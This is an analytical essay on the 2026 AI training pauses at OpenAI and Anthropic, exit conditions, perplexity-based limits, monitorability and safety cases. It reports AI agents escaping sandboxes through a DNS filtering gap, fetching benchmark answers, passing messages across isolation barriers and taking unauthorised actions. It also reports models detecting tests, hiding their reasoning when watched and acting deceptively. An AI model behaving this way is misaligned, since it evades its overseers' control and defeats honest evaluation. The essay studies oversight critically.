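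An American slowdown of a few months is easiest to justify if the US keeps its compute advantage, companies secure their weights, and researchers use the time to reduce the risk substantially. It should also leave American developers with enough research compute to stay ahead of a pooled Chinese project. A single company has a weaker case for slowing down alone, because its closest rivals may be only weeks behind and have similar amounts of compute. It should still do so if it has a clear lead, if the measure is only a small burden, or if its own next model is the main danger. If a less careful company would take its place, slowing down could increase the overall risk.

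If making AI safe will take many years, no unilateral slowdown will be long enough. Lifland would still have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. The initial pause could last only about as long as the US lead over China, so the plan depends on finding out within months whether China will agree.

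## What must be achieved before development resumes?

Anyone who asks for a slowdown should explain what work the time is for and how people will know when that work is done.

### What the time is for

According to NDTV Profit, Amodei's September essay gives four priorities: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. Today, it would be much easier to tell whether the work was finished for some of these than for others.

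Operational excellence means running a laboratory without avoidable mistakes in monitoring, data management, training environments or sandboxes, which seal models off from the outside world. This aim might be met when no model can escape the training system and staff would stop any attempt within minutes. It is the easiest of the four aims to measure, because a company can have people or models attack its defences and count how often they get through. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, though this is OpenAI's own account. A sandbox that holds today's best model may fail to hold the next one, so a good result stops being valid once a more capable model arrives.

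Alignment research, once finished, could produce a model that doesn't deceive people or exceed its permissions, even when nobody would notice. Tests can show that a model doesn't meet this standard. OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to go ahead without asking, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because recent models can often tell when they are being tested.

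An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog describes a more modest goal, which is for a company to be able to correct course if it has built a misaligned model. The essay proposes many largely independent defences, such as inspecting a model's internals, staging attacks and monitoring the model after release. Three independent defences that each miss one dangerous model in ten would together miss only one in a thousand. But if the same trick works against all three, together they still miss one in ten. A company would therefore have to measure how independent its defences are, which is harder than measuring how well each one works.

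Interpretability has the most ambitious goal. Amodei once described it as an extremely accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and conceded that AI as a whole was further ahead than the effort to understand it. One way to measure progress would be to train models with hidden flaws and see how often researchers find them without being told what to look for. A high success rate would be encouraging, but planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones.

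Work on testing and evaluation would be finished when tests predict how a model behaves in real use. A company can check those predictions only after real use has begun. It can also track whether models recognise that they are being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends tracking this and setting levels that block further work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless expects alignment audits to become less reliable as models get better at noticing them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. This favours doing the work during a pause, when testers only have to catch up with existing models.

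### One year or many?

Amodei expects that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, though he gives no figure for the risk before or after. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small.

Both could be right, because they describe different targets. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work halves it every year. After two years it is 12.5%, a great reduction, but it takes almost six years to fall below 1%. If it starts at 10%, that takes a little over three years. If safety work removes only a fifth of the remaining risk each year, getting from 10% to 1% takes more than ten years. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how people can agree on how fast safety research moves and still want slowdowns of very different lengths. Amodei also wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small", so he needs to explain how much of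 that reduction he expects in the first year or two.

AI could shorten the work by doing much of the safety research itself. Pachocki thinks it will probably help with alignment and monitoring, but not fast enough to match how much AI could accelerate pretraining, where he thinks an avalanche of advances is possible "as soon as 2027". One reason to take this forecast seriously is that a program can often score an attempt to improve capabilities, whereas in alignment research it is often hard to know whether to trust the score. A year of automated safety research might therefore produce many results that people need a long time to check.

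If Pachocki is right, a slowdown helps safety work more when it keeps AI out of capabilities R&D but lets it help with safety than when it restricts both equally. Nobody can reliably say how much safer a one-year slowdown would make the next model, which is a reason to end a slowdown when developers reach a stated result and not simply on a date.

### Turning a promise into an exit condition

A company can hardly break a promise to "improve security", because almost any change counts as an improvement. To turn the promise into an exit condition, the company has to add seven things to it before the pause begins. The table shows an invented example that no company has adopted.

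| Part | Constructed example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | AI agents in training cannot reach outside computers, and staff quickly stop any that try | Nobody knows what "security" covers |
| Measure | Escapes, missed alerts and minutes until the training run stops, in staged escape attempts | The company can choose whichever number improved |
| Required level | In 300 attempts, no escapes, no missed alerts, and every run stopped within 30 minutes | Any improvement counts as success |
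| Evidence | Complete logs of attempts by the company's strongest model, using methods its security staff had not seen | The company can show only its good results |
| Judge | An outside assessor, named in advance | The company marks its own work |
| Deadline | 90 days after the pause begins | The work can drift |
| Consequence of failure | Training stays paused until the company passes a new set of attempts | Failure changes nothing |

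The 30-minute limit is stricter than a rule OpenAI announced in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and staff should then pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A dangerous agent could therefore keep working for about an hour. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20% to the compute that the monitored models use, so a stricter rule might be expensive.

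OpenAI's rule specifies both a measure and a level. OpenAI also said its largest training run would stay on hold while it established "more evidence of alignment." That statement gives a goal and a consequence, but not how much evidence would be enough.

The number of staged attempts matters too. If nothing escapes in 300 attempts, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed. But at a 1% success rate, about 12 agents would escape from a group of 1,200, the size of the swarm in the Hugging Face incident, if each tried once. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds would take about 30,000 attempts without an escape. The calculation also assumes that the staged attempts resemble real ones, which nobody can guarantee when the model is more inventive than its testers.

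Exit conditions are harder to write for research than for engineering. A company can promise to repair a sandbox by March, but it cannot promise to discover how to read a model's goals by then. It could instead promise effort, such as a quarter of its compute, but might use all of that and find nothing. A more useful condition would specify what the company may do until someone makes the discovery, such as train only models that its existing monitors can supervise.

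The first version of a condition will sometimes be wrong. For example, researchers may learn during the pause that a test measures the wrong thing. The company should be able to tighten its conditions at any time, but should need the judge's agreement to loosen them.

### OpenAI's proposal: stop at a score, continue when monitoring works

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on capability limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later. The proposal needs perplexity and other tests to determine when a developer has to stop, and a measure of monitorability to determine when it may continue past the first limit. Monitorability is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

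To calculate perplexity, a researcher takes text the model did not see in training and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token, a word or piece of a word, that actually came next. If there are N tokens and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Raising e to that power gives its perplexity, which is 2.

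OpenAI published its log-perplexities on a fixed sample of its own code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the main figures. The middle column shows them converted, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
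| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities expected |

Small improvements in the score have come with large changes in what models can do, and Pachocki admits it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear where. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the range in the last row is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants the industry to adopt.

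Perplexity has one clear advantage over a cap on compute in that it registers improvements from better algorithms, which let a company build a stronger model with the same compute. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, makes roughly this point in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Pachocki himself acknowledges several weaknesses. Companies use different training data and test sets, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to success at any particular task. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

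The last weakness is the most serious for a limit. According to thezvi, OpenAI's scores show little difference between the pretraining of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measures, which would have to cover the gains from reinforcement learning.

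A model can also be right more often and still have a worse perplexity score. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that when a model becomes more confident, its perplexity improves only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two tokens. The first is right 60% of the time and always gives its choice a 60% chance, so its log-perplexity is 0.67. The second is right 70% of the time but always gives its choice a 95% chance, so its log-perplexity is 0.93, because the formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. A rule banning models with a log-perplexity below 0.8 would allow the more accurate model and ban the less accurate one.

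Comparing companies is difficult but possible. Different models divide text into tokens differently, and a model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests measuring uncertainty per byte of text instead of per token, which removes this problem. Microsoft has reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test set and the same way of dividing text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own scores, because the test set comes from the company's internal code. Publishing the code would not solve this for long, since companies could train on it. An outside body could keep a secret test set and run it on every company's models.

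Many current monitors read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. They can catch a model more easily if it writes down its plan to cheat. OpenAI chose monitorability for the first threshold because its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. One milestone Pachocki has in mind is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

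A company could test its monitors by staging misbehaviour and counting how much of it they catch, but it would also have to count false alarms. Suppose a model performs a million tasks and misbehaves in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 99% of the misbehaviour and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other tasks produces about 10,100 alerts, of which only 99 are real. Staff who have 30 minutes to assess each alert might soon start dismissing them. An exit condition therefore needs to set both a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate.

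The result could still be misleading if the model hides its intentions only when its actions have real consequences. Developers may also accidentally teach a model to hide bad intentions if an automated grader penalises it for writing them in its reasoning. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders not see the reasoning at all.

Pachocki asks for a standard that specifies both a first limit and what developers must achieve before going beyond it, but his proposal does not yet do this. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how it would be measured or who would verify it. Of the seven parts, the proposal has a goal and some candidate measures. Anthropic prefers tests of specific capabilities, but thezvi complains that the company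 has not named a concrete alternative.

### Safety cases

No practical number of tests can show that a very rare failure will not happen. A safety case combines test results with reasons to expect them to hold. The method comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). For a model that a company wants to use for writing its own training code, the steps could be:

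1. The developer describes the model, what it can access and who supervises it. A case for this use does not cover any other.
2. It lists the ways the use could cause serious harm. For example, the model might secretly insert a flaw that makes its successor share its goals.
3. For each danger, it claims that the model could not cause the harm, would not try, or would not succeed before someone stopped it.
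4. It divides each claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for them.
5. Reviewers look for missing dangers and weak evidence. They approve the case, reject it or ask for more.
6. The developer reopens the case whenever the model, its access or the evidence changes.

The claim that a model could not cause the harm is usually the easiest to support, because a weak model fails at difficult tasks. As models become more capable, that claim stops being true, and developers have to rely on the model not attempting the harm or on their own ability to catch an attempt.

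Apollo Research, one of four outside assessors that OpenAI has engaged, will examine claims of this harder kind. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims: that training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, because if monitors cannot detect subversion, finding none in the tests or in internal use is weak evidence that there was none.

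OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on 29 September. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. Under the guidelines, several senior leaders should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the reviewers include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that the leaders responsible for a run should answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should stop automatically.

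OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each level of capability brings new kinds of complexity. By 18 November it said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The reviewers it names, a Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, are part of OpenAI's own organisation. A case that convinces them might not convince an outsider, and who should check the evidence is a separate problem.

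Amodei's checkpoints would also require evidence of safety. He thinks such assessments of behaviour may be harder to evade than limits on compute or on the use of AI in AI research.

### The case against relying on safety cases

Westover (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog. He criticises a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if they are not convinced.

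Westover's first objection is that blocking dangerous deployments comes too late. Even if a company had a perfect test for whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, he argues, spies could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for making it, before the company deployed anything. This approach also relies on stopping near the danger. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects.

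Waiting also makes it harder to coordinate. Rivals have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later, whereas one that slows down now shows it is serious by giving something up. A late halt might take governments by surprise and leave too little time for an international agreement. Companies might also avoid releasing models, or testing them on tasks where they could misbehave, so that nobody finds a reason to halt development. The public would then know less about how capable AI had become.

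Westover's second objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgements that lack a principled basis, and companies would press them to let development continue. He expects approval to become a formality, with companies taking the same risks as before. Similarly, thezvi cannot see how to specify a risk report that a company would find hard to game. He also accuses Anthropic of having written one safety framework to satisfy California law and another that it takes seriously.

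Westover adds two lesser objections to safety cases. Regulators or auditors could favour some companies over others, because safety cases are complicated and lack a common standard. Safety cases might also delay development for too long, postponing its benefits and letting an adversary build powerful AI first.

He would start with restrictions that do not require judging each model, such as forbidding companies to use models less than six months old for AI research, or limiting that research to 10% of the compute spending they reach by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security and alignment, and researchers would develop a proper science of risk assessment. He would then seek an international ban until people know how to build powerful AI safely. If that failed, he would have the United States sabotage China's progress to gain more time for safety work, although sabotage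 has obvious dangers of its own.

Much of the first objection applies to safety cases required before release, but a company can require them earlier. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already asked for safeguards during development once a model reached the "Critical" level, and the September guidelines apply to training. A case could also include the claim that a foreign state could not steal the model. If the company could not support that claim, training would stop before the model became worth stealing. But earlier reviews might also go a long time without stopping anything, so they would not persuade a rival that the company is serious.

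The second objection is harder to answer, but the best reply is that the developer should carry the burden of proof. If nobody can write a convincing case for a dangerous model, competent and independent reviewers should reject every case, and development should stop at that level. The system fails in the way Westover fears only if reviewers approve cases that do not convince them. That is a real danger, especially if the company pays or appoints them, but any rule that somebody has to enforce is open to similar pressure. For example, an auditor could give in to the company on which compute counts as AI research.

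Imperfect safety cases can also be useful. A team that has to write down why a training run is safe may discover that it can't answer an obvious question. thezvi doubts that following all of OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, but he still wants the company to follow them because they would be far better than current practice.

Deciding when it is safe to lift Westover's restrictions requires the risk assessment he wants researchers to develop. A sensible way to combine the two would be to limit the speed of development whatever the evidence, and let a developer exceed the limit only if independent reviewers accept its safety case. If the case was weak, the limit would stay in place and researchers would have time to learn how to write a better one. But if no case ever succeeded, the loss from waiting could be large.

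### If the goals prove out of reach

If a company reaches the deadline without meeting its exit condition, the better default is to extend the pause for a short, fixed period while someone other than the company decides whether the condition was too strict, the work too slow or the problem too hard. If development resumed automatically, the company would gain by doing little and waiting. But if the pause continued automatically until the condition was met, a badly written condition could turn a three-month delay into a permanent ban.

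A company that has not repaired its sandbox should stay paused, because it is able to make the repair and the lost revenue gives it a reason to hurry. But a company that has done all it could and still cannot understand its model might resume only the work that its present safeguards cover, such as serving customers with existing models and training weaker ones for specific uses.

Whether to keep waiting for a breakthrough depends on what another year is likely to achieve, not on how long the pause has lasted. In the earlier example, a year of safety work was supposed to lower a 10% risk to 8%. Suppose the risk is still 10% after that year, and researchers expect another year to lower it by only 0.2 percentage points. The break-even loss falls from 2.2% to 0.2%, so many people who supported the first year should oppose a second. But the lack of progress may also mean that the danger was greater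 than researchers thought. If they now put the risk at 30% and still think another year could lower it to 28%, the break-even loss rises to 2.8%. Researchers should therefore record before the pause what they expect to learn and when, so that they can later tell whether another year would achieve little or the danger is greater than they thought.

OpenAI says the industry should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement unless it can do so safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Amodei goes further and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. thezvi asks why Amodei thinks he would recognise this and then act on it. Anthropic could answer by specifying in advance which results would convince it that safety was impossible. For example, it could promise to stop if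 two successive models hid sabotage, staged as a test, from all its monitors and its researchers could not explain how.

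## What did the slowdowns of 2026 deliver?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed training twice on safety grounds between July and November 2026. Almost everything the public knows about these slowdowns comes from the companies themselves. Judging what the slowdowns achieved requires separating the companies' claims from what outsiders have seen, and checking whether each company said beforehand what it would have to do before resuming.

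### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

OpenAI's smallest pause affected only its own staff. A few of them had been using a model trained to work on long tasks, and it failed in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model, then used the failures to design new tests, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Researchers learned from the failures what to work on, which is the best use of a pause, but this account comes from OpenAI itself.

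The Hugging Face incident led to a much larger interruption. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could restart. By the end of July, Altman was saying the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

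OpenAI gave the details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and work on customer products. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the incident and because preliminary evidence suggested that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules.

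OpenAI announced the two-week pause only after it was over, so outsiders could not see the conditions for ending it beforehand. For the run it put on hold, the company had published only the open-ended goal of more evidence of alignment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement.

OpenAI reports that it used the time to put programs written by models into stronger sandboxes and to add barriers between risky work and the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers any use of tools. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still on hold until they could be moved to the new environments.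 OpenAI says it moved safety and alignment work first. It describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure for either.

METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on 26 August, which OpenAI describes as being about the alignment problems involved in the incident. The report did not test whether the August repairs worked.

Two later events suggest how much the August work had achieved. The first was the release of Astra, which began on 3 September. Rodriguez reports that safety testers found Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If that is right, any evidence of alignment OpenAI had gathered by then was not enough to convince its testers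 that Astra was safe. The second event was another escape, through the kind of barrier that OpenAI had spent August strengthening.

### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was allowed to search a stored copy of the web but not the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that when the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried and failed to query other search engines directly. It guessed that the question came from a known benchmark and downloaded the benchmark's questions to look for the answer. It also reached a public chatbot through a gap it found in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into numbers.

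OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, a much broader pause than the one in August. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for outside developers kept running normally, according to the Chinese news site Qianlong. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, connected the pause with agents that had probed government websites, while OpenAI's own report attributed it to the escape.

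This time OpenAI published its conditions before resuming. It said it would wait until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, or attacking its own systems to find their weaknesses. Someone could check whether the gap was closed. But the red-teaming condition didn't require any particular result, so OpenAI could have met it with a single afternoon of attacks.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of 11 days, which starts with the escape. The wider pause began later, and OpenAI had announced it by 25 September, so it lasted between six and 11 days.

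In its red-teaming, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software bugs and badly configured services, which let them get out of their sandboxes, into other systems and onto the live internet. They could also pass messages across barriers meant to isolate them. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much popular web software uses. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), updated versions of Brotli and a public record of the flaw have since been released. That record is rare among the results of the year's slowdowns because people outside the company can inspect it.

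A pause of less than two weeks therefore found and closed real holes, which is good evidence that short pauses can be useful. The August pause, however, had left those holes open. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or that the monitors would notice. A stricter condition would have required a new round of attacks after the repairs, with no escapes.

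OpenAI also permanently stopped training the model that had escaped. The training procedure had correctly penalised the attempt, but the company still decided to start over, so it evidently did not trust the penalty to correct the behaviour.

METR and Redwood provided some outside evidence on 22 October, but it came from a separate pilot review earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this. Their review shows that outsiders can find faults a company has missed, but it does not show whether OpenAI was ready to resume on 1 October.

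By 30 November, OpenAI was saying it had paused in September "to undertake safety and security work". This is accurate, but the passage doesn't mention the escape, which makes a response to a failure sound like a precaution.

### Models held back from customers

On 28 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. This is the year's clearest case of poor alignment results keeping a finished model off the market. However, the results came from OpenAI's own tests, and the company was not reported to have set any condition for releasing the model later.

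Earlier in the year, Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for longer, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches reports. But an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos in April, on the day Anthropic announced that the model was too dangerous for the public.

In November, Anthropic said it had postponed the general release of some other advanced models because they had not met its standards, and had limited its staff's use of one model while testing continued. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports both measures. Tech Trenches adds that the releases were on hold pending better classifiers, programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. Of these measures, only the limit on internal use could directly slow capabilities R&D, and how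 much it does depends on what staff would otherwise have used the model for.

Some interruptions were involuntary. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that the US government forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Not every restriction had to do with safety. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its compute, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). A company can therefore suspend or delay a product, or limit who can buy it, without slowing its research.

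### Anthropic's pause in July and August

Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had taken unauthorised actions during tests of their hacking abilities. The models were running without their normal safeguards, as the tests required, and one test ran in a third party's misconfigured environment. A month later the company revealed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pause covered its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

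Halting those tests was reasonable while they were leaking, but it meant Anthropic learned less about what its models could do. That loss would be harder to justify if the slowdown lasted longer than the repairs to the testing environment.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers at Anthropic moved to the security, reliability and privacy teams. Researchers who normally worked on pretraining turned to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing new features. Anthropic therefore gave up some commercial work as well as some research, which makes it harder to dismiss the pause as a gesture. But Axios noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed or paused only parts of their work.

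Anthropic says each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its old work. This is a good idea because it gives staff who want to return to building products a reason to finish the repairs. OpenAI's accounts of its own pauses mention no such criteria. But Anthropic's criteria determined when staff could return, not necessarily when training could resume, and the public learned about them only at the end of August, after most of the work was done. METR had a team inside Anthropic from 12 August, but its job was to study how fast AI was improving, not to approve the repairs.

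### Anthropic's delay of its next model

Anthropic's second slowdown is different because, by the company's account, nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January because it had raised its standards for training the next generation of models and needed time to meet them.

Most of the work Anthropic describes is meant to prevent theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

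These figures measure effort. The number of repairs does not show how many issues were serious or how many remain, and Amodei says the number is typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. Judging whether model weights are now safer would require knowing how often skilled attackers still get in.

The alignment work is harder to count. Anthropic says it is improving the tasks and data it trains models on. It also says that before using a significant new algorithm in training, it now assesses whether the algorithm would make models less safe or harder to monitor. That check could matter long after January, because it might lead the company to reject a method that would make its models more capable. Outsiders can't tell whether the check ever changes a decision unless Anthropic publishes at least one such rejection.

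Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He may be right commercially, even if the AI Futures Project is also right that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic has not yet reported any results from its experimental 14-day waiting period.

### The critics of that delay

The sharpest objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the delay happened. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides when the work is good enough, so the pause lasts "until Anthropic is satisfied". Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading.

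Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Even Tech Trenches believes there was some delay, because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. The filing does not establish that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November. An evaluator with access to the company's internal plans could check that, but thezvi says evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised.

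Amodei largely agrees with his critics about who should judge readiness. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which is partly why he is asking for a law. His position is consistent, but it does not make the January decision easier to check. Anthropic could help by naming the results it needs before January and letting someone else judge them.

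The complaint about product releases is weaker, because a company can release a finished model while postponing the next one. Several proposals for a slowdown would have companies devote more of their compute to customers. But the releases suggest that the delay has done Anthropic little harm so far. Its shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

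Tech Trenches is equally sceptical of the waiting period. Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and decides for itself which projects qualify. Amodei accepts in his essay that an evaluator could judge which work is exempt, but he has not announced that anyone will check compliance with the 14-day wait or publish a log of the jobs that used the new model. Such a log would be easy to keep, and without one a breach might go unnoticed even inside the company.

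Anthropic has still made some progress since June, when, according to Tech Trenches, it offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. The blogger called that a pledge the company would never have to keep. The November delay does not depend on what rivals do. thezvi, who wants much more, thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term. He adds that outsiders cannot always tell when the company had no choice.

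Other critics reject the whole approach. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic is not a safe laboratory. The technology analyst Ben Thompson called Amodei's September proposal unrealistic and aimed mostly at political control of AI. More transparency about the January date would satisfy neither, because the coalition objects to Anthropic building these models at all and Thompson objects to its wish for governments to restrain everyone.

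### Did rivals slow down?

Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report that Siddiqui summarises. No joint pause had followed by the end of November. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training during the summer, but each was responding to its own incident.

OpenAI's September pause had little effect on other companies. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the escape. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, although Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) says access was restricted at first. These releases make OpenAI's claim of a "real competitive cost" believable, but they do not show how large the cost was, because OpenAI kept selling its models and the pause was short.

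Google's Demis Hassabis proposed a gate for frontier models in July and supported a version of the antitrust waiver in September. Google does not appear to have announced a training pause of its own.

Meta also kept releasing models. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer with open weights, so anyone can download and run it, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for fewer American barriers to such models. An open release is the hardest kind to reverse. Zuckerberg's position is that each company can decide for itself when to wait. In September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and noted that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

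### The cases compared

| Slowdown and stated reason | What stopped | What went on | Conditions for resuming | What the company reports | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models for release; the largest planned run until 28 August | Smaller runs, other research, products | None public for the two-week pause; "more evidence of alignment" for the held run | Stronger sandboxes and wider monitoring | None of the repairs |
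| OpenAI, September: an agent reached the internet | Training, tests and tool use for the most capable models | ChatGPT and the developer service | Public beforehand: confirm the gap is closed, do more red-teaming | New flaws found and fixed | Public record of the Brotli flaw; none of OpenAI's internal repairs |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra: poor alignment results | Public release planned for October | Existing products | None reported | Release shelved | None reported |
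| Anthropic, July to August: unauthorised actions in tests | Riskier training environments, outside hacking tests, new product features | Other development | Exit criteria for reassigned teams, disclosed afterwards | About 150 engineers moved to security and related teams | None reported |
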